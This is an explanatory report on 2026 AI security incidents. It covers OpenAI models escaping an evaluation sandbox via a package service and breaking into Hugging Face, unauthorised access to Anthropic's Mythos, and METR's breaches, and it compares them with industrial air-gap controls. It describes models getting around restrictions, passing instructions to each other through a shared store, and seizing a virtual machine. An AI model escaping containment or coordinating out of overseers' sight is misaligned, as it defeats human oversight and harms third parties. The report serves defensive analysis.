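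The warning in late May was vaguer, but acting on it might have done the most good. By Willison's timeline, based on a talk that OpenAI's staff gave at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI began training a new "highly persistent" model on 11 June, about two weeks after the team noticed the internet access. This appears to be the model that did most of the damage in July. It trained while the package service was still open to misuse, and OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around their restrictions. Nobody can tell how the model would have behaved otherwise, but a security gap in a training environment can affect what a model learns, as well as what it can reach at the time. None of the older breaches had an equivalent, since a worm does not learn from the access it gets.

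An inspection of the settings would have flagged the open connections at Irregular but not this opening, because the package service was set up largely as OpenAI intended. South Korea's military had a comparable weak point in its antivirus relay server. An operator who deliberately leaves an opening has to consider what would happen if the software guarding it failed, and be ready to close the opening at the first sign of failure.

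### What rests on OpenAI's word

The evidence is much stronger for what happened at Hugging Face than for what OpenAI's staff knew beforehand.

| Part of the story | Who has described it from their own records |
|---|---|
| Internet access noticed in late May | OpenAI only |
| Alert of 27 June and the advice not to stop | OpenAI only |
| Outage, repairs and restart, 4 to 7 July | OpenAI only |
| Models' activity in the sandbox, 7 to 13 July | OpenAI, and METR from transcripts that OpenAI supplied |
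| Break-in at Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face and OpenAI |

Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July independently confirms that an AI system broke in over a weekend and reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that Hugging Face detected and contained the break-in. The weekend matches OpenAI's dates. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* reports that Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, also dated the break-in to 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face's later timeline starts on 9 July because it includes the models' preparations on other companies' systems. That timeline relies on OpenAI's account of the escape from the sandbox, and Hugging Face had no way to know about OpenAI's internal alerts.

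METR's investigation does not fill this gap. Its researchers spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7 July or later. They took no payment but used OpenAI's models for free during the work. OpenAI's own investigation and the earlier incidents in training were outside their scope, and they did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that the instructions OpenAI gave the models are also missing. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's main findings, but it was working for OpenAI.

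The warnings probably happened much as OpenAI describes. A company has little reason to invent an alert that its staff failed to act on, and false dates would be risky while officials are asking for its documents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and The Next Web counts 15 states that had told the company to preserve its records. OpenAI's explanation of why people acted as they did deserves more caution, because it is short and the company chose what to include.

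Those reasons could matter legally. Early in August, before OpenAI had published the full history of the warnings, the security writer Bruce Schneier asked why prosecutors were not charging it under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compared the incident to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped. But Robert Morris released his worm on purpose, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted the models to leave the sandbox. A case against the company would more likely depend on how much its staff understood on 27 June and 5 July. The messages they sent one another on those days would be better evidence of that than a report written seven weeks later.

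## Staff and outside firms with access to restricted AI models

A sandbox keeps an AI model away from outside systems, but developers of the most capable models also try to keep most people away from the models. They do this through restricted-access deployment, which means making a model available only to approved people or organisations, usually because the developer thinks the model would help criminals as much as its intended users. The boundary consists mainly of accounts, keys (long passwords that let a program use a model) and contracts. The people it protects include anyone a criminal might attack with the model's help.

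### Who gets access

The best-known case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and withheld from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. The company offered it for defensive work through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that participants could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports 12 launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Anthropic itself, and about 40 other organisations.

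Tech Brew (2026) reported that no outsider had a full list of the organisations with access, and that CISA, the US agency that helps protect critical infrastructure, was reportedly not among them. Other parts of the government did use Anthropic's models. In June, a US official said that Anthropic's Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems (Associated Press, 2026). Someone must have given the model either access to those systems or details about them.

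A customer normally sends requests to a model on the developer's or a cloud company's servers and gets answers back. Outside testers often need more access, such as a version without its usual safeguards or a view of the reasoning that the developer hides from customers. Some of the developer's own staff can reach the weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model independently. If someone steals a copy of the weights, the developer can't revoke it the way it can cancel a leaked access key within minutes.

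Access can also end suddenly. A US export order in June shut down versions of Mythos other than the preview. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept the preview, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access.

Every account is a permitted channel, and each approved organisation decides which of its own people may use it. David Lindner, chief information security officer of Contrast Security, estimated that thousands of people probably had access to Mythos Preview through the partner companies. "It was bound to happen," he said of the newly reported unauthorised use (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*).

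The chance of a leak rises with the number of people who have access. In a hypothetical case where 52 organisations each gave 50 people access, 2,600 people would have it. If each of them independently had a one in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be about 93%. At one in 10,000 per person, it would still be about 23%. A developer can vet organisations carefully and still know very little about most of the people who get access through them.

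### The reports about Mythos Preview

On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it, two weeks earlier. The report relied on documents and one unnamed person.

Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview" through computer systems run by one of its vendors. It said it had no evidence of any effect on its own core systems or of activity beyond the vendor's systems.

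The other details come from reporters. The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that it had access but weaker evidence of how it got that access. One member reportedly worked for a contractor, which SiliconANGLE (2026) described as a firm that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group reportedly used the model regularly, out of curiosity and not for hacking. This claim is the hardest to check, because the people who broke the rules had good reason to describe their behaviour as harmless.

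The outcome is unclear. On 23 April, Quiroz-Gutierrez, citing Bloomberg, wrote that the group still had access. The trade site VKTR reported that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it had cut the group off, or whether anyone had used the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic's wording suggests it learned of the problem from the journalists, though it may have known more than it said.

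If the reports are right, the group got in through a firm hired to test the model, so a shorter customer list would not have kept it out. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, described Project Glasswing as limiting the model to "secure partner and vendor environments with strong access controls". The vendor's environment was therefore part of the boundary, but Anthropic did not directly control the vendor's staff, just as operators of industrial sites do not directly control their contractors.

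Anthropic had also made mistakes. The public first heard of Mythos when Fortune found details of it that the company had left in a publicly accessible database. In its risk report on the model, Anthropic acknowledged errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these errors posed significant risks with this model, but said the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable ones.

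### Deliberate and unwitting insiders

In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with planting a listening device in a conference room that the company's executives used. If the allegations are true, he is an example of an insider who acted deliberately. He did not enter a plea at his first court appearance, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026), and OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

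A company can often find an unwitting insider's mistake by asking staff what they have connected, but someone who plants a microphone is unlikely to admit it. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports researchers' calls for tighter limits on employees' access to sensitive information. Such limits help against both unwitting and deliberate insiders because they reduce what anyone can give away.

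The contractor's employee in the Mythos case is harder to classify. Someone who lets friends try a restricted model knows it's against the rules, but may not expect any harm. The CERT definition of an unintentional insider can include such a person, as it does the guard who doesn't bother to check badges. But Anthropic has not confirmed that any employee of the contractor was involved, or said what any such person understood.

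### METR's two security incidents

METR, the independent evaluator that investigated OpenAI's escaped models, had security problems of its own earlier in 2026. Its work requires access that criminals would like to have. METR (2026) sorts its data and keys into four levels:

| Level | Information | Keys |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Transcripts and results that anyone can read | None |
| Generic model access | Unpublished results from public models | Keys to public models |
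| Sensitive model access | Results from private models, and outputs that include hidden reasoning | Keys to private models, hidden reasoning or models without their usual safeguards |
| Highly sensitive information | Companies' training methods, release dates and internal incidents | None |

Researchers can work fairly freely with the first two levels, while METR keeps the other two behind internal barriers.

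In March a researcher with access only to the lower levels was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The researcher had deliberately put the server online behind a Google login, but a flaw in its app, which an AI had largely written, silently turned the login off. For several days anyone could reach the server. An attacker found it, stole a key to public models and used the key for three weeks.

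The stolen usage was worth about $600,000, or nearly $29,000 a day. METR took so long to notice partly because its evaluations also use huge amounts of computing and often produce strange error messages. The developer had given METR the credits for free, so no bill arrived, and METR had no way to set a spending limit on the key. Irregular has similarly said that attacks are hard to spot in the logs of hacking tests. People who test AI models see so much unusual activity that they may need a separate alarm for things that are easy to measure, such as spending.

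The second incident came in May, when someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it. The hackers seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to the newest models. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a way to query a database through its public website for reading transcripts. The queries were supposed to return only public data, but a bug could have let someone reach unpublished results. METR had meant the database to hold nothing sensitive, but staff had mistakenly included some data from the third level.

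METR shut down nearly all its public services when it received the warning. A few days later it restored the faulty service without noticing the bug, much as OpenAI resumed its tests with another flaw still in its package service. An independent security researcher then found and reported the bug. METR took the service offline again and paid the researcher a reward.

METR concluded that nobody accessed sensitive information in either incident. In March, the researcher's limited access protected the more valuable keys. In May, the attackers tried the exposed service in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug. They would also have had to identify and download the sensitive transcripts without causing a single error, which METR considers highly unlikely.

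This is METR's own account. METR investigated with an outside security firm, Calif, and several AI companies saw the text before publication, which led to minor wording changes. METR needs those companies to trust it, so it has an interest in a reassuring conclusion. But it also published several embarrassing details that outsiders would probably never have discovered, including the missing spending limit and the faulty service that it restored.

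Both incidents began with ordinary mistakes by METR's own people. METR has since clarified its rules about keeping its keys or data on personal equipment, and now reviews the security of researchers' apps before they go online. It has also moved its public services to an environment separate from its internal systems, so that a mistake in one no longer exposes the other.

### Delivering models to air-gapped customers

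Armed forces and intelligence agencies do much of their work on networks that cannot connect to an AI developer's servers, so they need a copy of the model on those networks. Microsoft said in 2024 that it had put OpenAI's GPT-4 on a cloud with no internet connection for US intelligence agencies. The model was static: it could read the agencies' files but did not learn from them, so any improvement had to come in a new version. Google offers its Gemini models on an air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud. According to Google's documentation, this version never needs to connect to Google or the internet.

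A delivery includes the weights, the software that runs them, and any classifiers meant to block misuse. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte each, take up a terabyte and fit on a drive the size of a phone.

Each step requires the customer to trust someone:

1. The developer trains and tests the model, then packages the files. The customer has to trust the training, which it didn't see, as well as the build system.
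2. The developer signs the files, which guards against later tampering but doesn't show that they are safe.
3. A courier, cloud company or contractor brings the files to the customer's site.
4. The customer's staff check the files on a separate machine and carry them across the gap.
5. An administrator installs the model and decides which files, tools and other systems it can reach.

The US National Security Agency and its partners in allied countries published guidance on several of these steps in April 2024. They advise organisations to verify the signature or checksum of every part of an AI system, inspect external models in a secure area before using them, and repeat a full evaluation before deploying a new version of a model.

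The last recommendation goes well beyond what most operators do with a software patch, because antivirus software can scan for malicious code packed in with the weights but can't predict how the model will behave. A new version might do most tasks better but be less likely to refuse a dangerous one. Testing for this takes time and skilled people, so a careful agency may run an old model for months while the developer's other customers have a newer one.

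A developer that runs a model on its own servers can look for misuse and close accounts. Once the weights are on a customer's isolated network, the developer has to rely on the customer to do both. The customer gains privacy because its questions stay on its own network, but it also becomes responsible for guarding the developer's valuable weights.

A person carrying a drive could bring in malware, as happened with agent.btz. They could also lose a drive holding an unprotected copy of the weights, which could give the model to whoever finds it.

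### Whether outside testing is worth the access

The case against outside testers is that they hold the kind of access that restriction is supposed to limit. The contractor in the Mythos reports was apparently a testing firm, and Irregular's environments gave models from four developers a route to the internet. According to the Israeli news site CTech, Anthropic had real-time monitoring but, because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner, had not set it up to detect that kind of incident. Adding a firm therefore gave another group access and made it less clear who was responsible for monitoring.

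Companies that sell testing tools can add to the problem. *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an October intrusion at Comet, whose Opik platform tests and monitors AI applications. Someone used an inactive account's key to enter a few of Comet's internal test workspaces and obtained 29 keys. An AI provider alerted Comet to the unusual activity. Brinsa is a consultant writing on a company blog, so this is a minor example, but the forgotten account resembles the maintenance connection that nobody removed from South Korea's military network.

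However, outside testers have found things that developers missed or had not published. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic discovered the fourth of its break-ins while collecting transcripts to give to METR. METR had not begun to read them, so preparing for an outside review was enough to uncover the incident.

The public also learned much more about the models' reasoning from METR's report on the Hugging Face attack than it had from OpenAI's. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) wrote that OpenAI's report left most of the important questions unanswered, and he was far more struck by METR's. He is one commentator, with strong views on AI risk, but it is hard to see how anyone outside OpenAI could have learned as much without METR's access.

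Refusing access to outside testers would also remove only a small part of the risk, because thousands of employees and customers would still have accounts. The public would then have to rely on each developer's own claims about its most dangerous models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the break-ins partly to a failure of operational security, and a company that has had such a failure is poorly placed to judge alone whether it has fixed the problem.

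Outside testing therefore seems worth its risks, but the amount of access should depend on the task. Someone investigating a past incident, as METR did at OpenAI, needs transcripts and time with the staff, but doesn't need to take home a key to an unreleased model. A firm measuring how well a new model can hack does need to run it without safeguards, often thousands of times, and a mistake in this work would do the most harm. METR's March incident is encouraging because the researcher who made the mistake had no key to anything more sensitive than a public model.

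## Controls on what crosses the boundary, and how well they carry over to AI

No single control would have prevented all of these breaches. A virus scan would probably have saved an American power company three weeks in 2012, but it would not have closed the open internet connection in Irregular's AI tests. Operators therefore use several independent protections, an approach called defence in depth, so that the failure of one does not open the system.

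The most detailed official advice comes from industry. NIST's *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (2025) is a two-page guide to USB drives and similar media in industrial plants. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes power-grid security standards, which become binding in the United States when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. In August 2026, Anthropic issued rules with much the same purpose to the firms that test its models.

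### USB drives and contractors' equipment

NIST advises plants to allow portable media only when expressly authorised for particular people and purposes, and to distrust any drive the plant does not own. It recommends scanning each drive before and after use, on a different machine if the one that needs the files is too old to run a scanner. NIST also suggests locking unneeded ports or filling them with epoxy.

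NERC's *Cyber Security — Configuration Change Management and Vulnerability Assessments* (2020), a non-binding guide to the grid rules, adds that the scanning computer should be outside the protected system, since the scan could otherwise infect that system. NERC does not call for a total ban on drives and laptops, because they are "often the only way to transport files" into secure areas.

Japan's army already required scans, so it needed a control that did not depend on staff remembering the rule. NIST recommends allowlisting, which can make a computer refuse any drive the organisation hasn't registered. That would have blocked a soldier's own drive even if nobody had scanned it. Neither scanning nor allowlisting would have helped much against Stuxnet, which antivirus products did not yet recognise.

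NIST also recommends write-protecting a drive when staff only need to read its files. This is an easy precaution against spying, because malware can't copy stolen files onto a write-protected drive. The main drawback of all these measures is delay. Staff with work to finish will tolerate only so much inconvenience before they stop complying, so a scanning station should be close to the machines it serves.

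Contractors' laptops are harder to control. NERC holds a grid company responsible for keeping malicious code out even though it doesn't manage these laptops. The company reviews the contractor's protections, and the contractor has to fix any inadequate ones before connecting. After its virus outbreak, TSMC introduced an automatic block so that staff no longer have to remember this kind of check, though a block may delay an urgent repair.

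The grid rules reached smaller sites slowly. FERC (2018) told NERC to deal with malicious code on outsiders' portable devices at "low-impact" sites, where a failure would do less damage to the grid. Rules on suppliers' remote access to those sites followed five years later, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Approves Vendor-Focused Cybersecurity Protections for Low-Impact Systems* (2023). A similar rule might have revealed the consultant's data line at Davis-Besse.

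### Links that carry data one way

A data diode is hardware that lets data through in only one direction. The right direction depends on which side needs protection. A power plant can use one to send production figures to the office while receiving nothing back. That setup would have kept the Slammer worm on the corporate side at Davis-Besse. An AI sandbox needs the opposite setup, which lets software components in and nothing out.

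Keirstead, an outside expert quoted by The Stack, said that high-security tests normally put the sandbox behind a hardware diode. He thought OpenAI's models should have asked an operator outside the sandbox for each package, and the operator should have put it where the models could read it but not change it. The package service would then have had no internet connection for the models to misuse. The requests and the final answers would still have needed a way out, but an operator can inspect a short text request far more easily than general network traffic.

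Many useful jobs need data to flow both ways, which a diode prevents. An engineer can't repair a turbine remotely through one, and the sender of a file gets no confirmation that it has arrived. A plant with an outward-only link still has to bring in updates by hand, so it also needs the controls on USB drives. Diodes don't inspect what passes through them, so an inward link to a military network would let in malware as readily as useful files, though it would stop stolen secrets from leaving by the same route.

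### Staged updates and restarts

NERC expects a grid company to verify who supplied a piece of software and that nobody has altered it before installing it. The company can also try changes in a test environment that models the real system without duplicating it exactly, which makes testing affordable when the equipment is too expensive to buy twice. This testing works well for finding updates that cause crashes, such as the infected installers in the Havex campaign, but it is poor at finding well-hidden code like that used in the SolarWinds attack.

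NERC's rules on recording changes are at least as useful. Companies list each system's operating system, installed software, custom programs, open network ports and security patches, then watch for unauthorised changes. Comparing the package service with such a list on 27 June would probably have revealed the software that OpenAI's models had begun adding to it the day before.

A restart after a breach calls for the same caution as an update. If OpenAI had restarted its cyber evaluations in July with a small batch and watched it closely for a day or two, staff might have found the remaining flaw before the models reached Hugging Face. The evaluations would have been delayed only briefly.

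### Testing the boundary before each run

Anthropic now tells outside testers to verify the sandbox's configuration before every evaluation. The simplest check is to try to open an outside web page from the test machine, which takes a few minutes and would have exposed the problem at Irregular. Irregular adds that testers also have to recheck fictional company names, because a real business may have registered the matching web address since an engineer invented the name.

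Anthropic also wants testers to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox beforehand. They should do this under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox, and tell the model to stop and report if it gets out. This takes much more staff time, which will be difficult for a firm with deadlines as short as Irregular's.

Testers should also confirm that each task has a solution. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that models discussed in their improvised message exchange. Removing them might have prevented much of the trouble. But some may be solvable but very difficult, and a test without difficult tasks can't measure the best models.

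A boundary test covers only the routes someone thinks to try. OpenAI's rebuilt package service seemed secure until a model found another flaw in it.

### Denying connections by default

An administrator can block known dangers and allow everything else, or allow a short list of connections and block everything else. The second policy, called deny by default, is safer because a forgotten setting leaves a connection closed. This kind of restriction helped customers who ran SolarWinds' altered software on servers without internet access. Anthropic has set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, and tells outside testers that their sandbox should connect only to the model.

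The list takes work to maintain, since every new tool may need an entry, and busy staff may be tempted to add broad ones. Each entry is also an opening. OpenAI had approved the connection to its package service. It now bars high-risk tests from reaching the internet, even indirectly, but lets them use a service that supplies stored copies of internet content for specific tasks. That may be a reasonable compromise, but it is another shared service, and OpenAI should assume that a model will eventually find a flaw in it.

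### Exceptions that expire

The maintenance connector in South Korea's military network and the consultant's line at Davis-Besse stayed in place partly because nobody had to decide to keep them. An exception with an end date closes unless someone renews it. NERC's rules apply this idea to a limited extent by counting a laptop or drive as temporary only if it stays connected for 30 days or less.

Permanent exceptions have worried FERC too. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved 11 revised grid standards containing the phrase "per system capability", which excuses equipment that cannot meet a requirement. Companies would have applied this exception themselves, but according to PolicyRisk, they will have to report each use, explain why they need it and describe what they are doing instead. The standards become mandatory in 2028 (Troutman Energy Report, 2026). Reporting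 helps regulators find exceptions but does not limit how long they last.

For AI tests, an expiry date alone is not enough, because a new model can arrive the week after someone approves an exception. AISI's permission for internet access should have lapsed when it began testing more capable models. Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, goes further and argues that testers should reassess the risk whenever a long-running task changes or the model acquires new capabilities (Ramesh, 2026, *When the sandbox won't hold*).

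Renewals take time, and people may come to approve them automatically, as many users of coding agents do with permission requests. Access also tends to grow because it is useful. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that it now routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused outright a year earlier. It may have had good reasons, but someone should have to restate them at each renewal.

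### Live monitoring with authority to stop

AISI stopped its tests within about an hour of an alert, whereas OpenAI's on-call staff let a suspicious run continue on 27 June. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign, and it now expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the sign is a false alarm.

This rule would have mattered on 19 July. The models read OpenAI's stored secrets two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, so a pause within an hour of the alert would have come in time.

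The main drawback of monitoring is false alarms. A monitor that wrongly stopped one run in 1,000 would have interrupted about 141 of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed. That seems a minor problem, since testers can repeat those runs. Stopping a power station is far more serious, so its security staff need the authority to cut an outside connection while the equipment keeps running.

Monitoring a connection that nobody needs is a poor substitute for closing it, because monitors can also have flaws. In March 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. Willison (2026) describes a test by the security researcher Johann Rehberger in which Claude Code's automatic checker let a malicious program start. In a few runs, the checker then blocked Claude's attempt to shut the program down.

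### How small risks add up

Suppose files or equipment cross a plant's boundary 1,000 times a year, and each crossing has a 0.1% chance of bringing in an undetected problem. If the crossings are independent, the chance of at least one such problem in a year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Halving the risk of each crossing to 0.05% lowers the yearly chance to about 39%. Halving the number of crossings has almost exactly the same effect, and may be easier if staff are making unnecessary trips. To get the yearly chance down to 5%, the plant would have to cut the risk per crossing to about 0.005%, or one in 20,000.

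A second check helps only if it catches problems that the first one misses. If each check misses 10% of problems and they fail independently, only 1% of problems get past both. But if both use the same antivirus product, the second may miss everything the first missed.

| Checks on each crossing | Problems that get through | Chance of at least one in 1,000 crossings |
|---|---|---|
| No new check | 100% | 63% |
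| One check that misses 10% | 10% | 9.5% |
| Two identical checks | 10% | 9.5% |
| Two checks, where the second misses half of what the first missed | 5% | 4.9% |
| Two independent checks | 1% | 1.0% |

In practice, checks often share a weakness. Japan's army required drives to be scanned both on receipt and during use, but a drive that came in outside official procurement could miss both scans. OpenAI's models read credentials for the company's monitoring tool while they were misbehaving, so a failure of isolation could have led to a failure of monitoring. Two checks are more likely to be independent if they work in different ways and different people run them. Comparing a file with the supplier's original and scanning it for viruses work well together, because the comparison doesn't depend on anyone having seen the malware before.

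AI developers run so many tests that they need a much lower risk per run than plants need per crossing. A sandbox that failed on average once in 100,000 runs would still have about a 76% chance of failing at least once in 141,006 runs.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI have changed

All three organisations announced changes in August 2026. Some were already in place and others were planned, but the announcements are not always clear about which are which. For example, OpenAI lists several measures under the heading "Changes made" but describes them in the text as still in development.

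| Organisation | Done, by its own account | Under way or promised | Claims that outsiders have not tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Disabled ExploitGym, removed the package service from the test environment and stopped using the model mainly responsible | Narrower network access, tools for halting tests across the company, automatic shutdown if nobody answers an alert | Its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in |
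| Anthropic | Added a program that blocks escape attempts as they happen, moved high-risk internal cyber tests to stronger isolation and resumed outside tests under new rules | Repairs to other sandbox settings, rules for partners that use Mythos 5 without its usual safeguards | A search of recent internal tests found no model that had broken out of its own sandbox |
| AISI | Stopped the tests and restricted internal access to its most capable models | Finer network controls for simulated networks, live monitoring, checks that tasks have solutions, a requirement to justify internet access | None about how well the new controls work |

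AISI made its announcement on 4 August, OpenAI on 26 August and Anthropic on 31 August, so they may since have finished some of the promised work. Irregular has also promised more manual review, an internal team to challenge its assumptions and a paper on best practice.

The changes Anthropic has completed address its failures fairly directly. It admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and it has added monitoring that can intervene. But it has not said what share of escape attempts the monitoring catches. Its search of past tests also found settings that models had exploited without affecting anything outside the sandbox, and it was still correcting these when it published its report.

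OpenAI's plan, the most ambitious, calls for two separate layers of network isolation, so that a model that controls a sandbox, or even a whole cluster of machines, should still be unable to get out. This is the right response to July's events, but it will take longer than removing the package service, which OpenAI has already done. Until the new layers are in place, that removal is the most reassuring change, because it does not depend on a new system working as planned.

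When AISI published its report, it had promised most of its changes but not yet made them. It already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations, however, so it would be extending a familiar method to the tests that lacked it.

### How far the older cases apply to AI

Most older malware, such as agent.btz, needed a person or an existing connection to cross the boundary, and its developers had to decide in advance how it would spread. A capable model can look for a way across while it is running and try another if the first is blocked, as one did in OpenAI's sandbox.

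The calculation with 1,000 crossings therefore understates the difficulty with AI, because it assumes that every crossing carries the same risk and that none affects the others. OpenAI found that models were more likely to use the message exchange when they had more time to work, and models that found a way out could leave information for others. The risk also changes with each new model, even if the settings stay the same, so an opening that was safe for years with one generation may be unsafe with the next.

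Some controls carry over poorly to AI. Antivirus software can't predict how a model will behave, and a list of approved drives is little use against a program already inside the isolated system.

The older lessons still fit most of the incidents at Irregular, where the connection was open. Irregular thinks better use of existing safeguards could prevent most such incidents today, although this may change as models improve. Even in OpenAI's case, the model's abilities may have mattered less than people assumed. Thomas Ptacek, quoted by Willison, believes a freely available model from 2025 could have made a similar escape with the right software around it. He says people are surprised only because they assume "OpenAI has sounder sandboxes". If he is right, ordinary security work could still achieve a great deal.

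In some ways a model is easier to control than a worm, because it can follow instructions. Anthropic tells testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", since the second sentence may be false and mislead the model. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and software used in OpenAI's products. Such measures are worth using, but they can't replace closing the connection. AISI argues that containment should not depend on "the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

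### What the known cases leave out

Choosing controls by asking which past breach each would have prevented relies on a biased sample. Attacks that scanning stops and spies who avoid detection both tend to go unrecorded, so scanning may look less useful than it is, and protection against spies less urgent. Hindsight also makes every control look more effective, because it is easy to imagine that staff would have used it correctly on the day of the breach.

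Better records of ordinary failures would make these controls easier to evaluate. PolicyRisk reports that NERC will have to give FERC anonymous yearly totals of the exceptions that grid companies use, sorted by requirement and type of equipment. The first totals are due in 2029, a year after the new standards become mandatory. AI developers could publish similar counts of sandbox faults that caused no harm. Anthropic has mentioned finding such faults but hasn't said how many. Until more of these figures exist, the case for most controls rests on how they work and on a few well-documented failures, and nobody can say precisely how much risk each control removes.

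### Realism and isolation in AI tests

Tight isolation may also make a test less informative. Irregular argues that internet access is sometimes critical, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it may miss what they could do with a model. This objection is serious because a developer that underestimates a model may release it with too few safeguards, putting the public at risk instead of the few organisations that a test might affect.

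Testers can provide much of the realism of a live internet connection by supplying a fixed collection of software packages and saved copies of web pages, then running most tests offline. When a test needs the internet, Anthropic's rule is to first work out with the tester whether they can reliably detect and halt a model that goes beyond its task, which seems the right condition. If they can't, the developer should accept a less realistic result and add stronger safeguards at release to allow for the uncertainty.

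### Doubts about sandboxes

Some security specialists doubt that even a closed sandbox will hold. A common way to build a sandbox is with a virtual machine, which is a software imitation of a complete computer. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes the security company Trail of Bits, which used one to test an OpenAI model built for cybersecurity work. The company concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is "not enough to contain a modern, cyber-capable AI agent". OpenAI's experience supports this conclusion, since on 9 July two of its models separately took full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox.

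This is a reason for caution about OpenAI's plan to run all its high-risk code in virtual machines, but it also supports having a second layer of controls. The network controls outside the virtual machine still blocked a direct connection to the internet. They failed to contain the model only because it could get around them through the package service.

Matthew Green, a Johns Hopkins University cryptographer who says he mostly referees other people's arguments about AI, raises a different problem in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026). In a passage that Willison quotes, he points out that OpenAI's models were in separate sandboxes but left each other instructions in a shared package store, and that these instructions changed what the recipients did. Sandboxing each model separately does little to control the messages that pass between them.

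Testers can deal with this by giving each run its own copy of the packages, though this takes more storage and is less convenient. Green is more concerned about personal AI agents, which people run separately but which exchange email and shared documents. He thinks this could allow a worm to spread from agent to agent. Owners can't block these exchanges, because reading and answering messages is a large part of what the agents are for. They can still limit what an agent does after reading a message from a stranger, for example by requiring it to ask before sending files or spending money.
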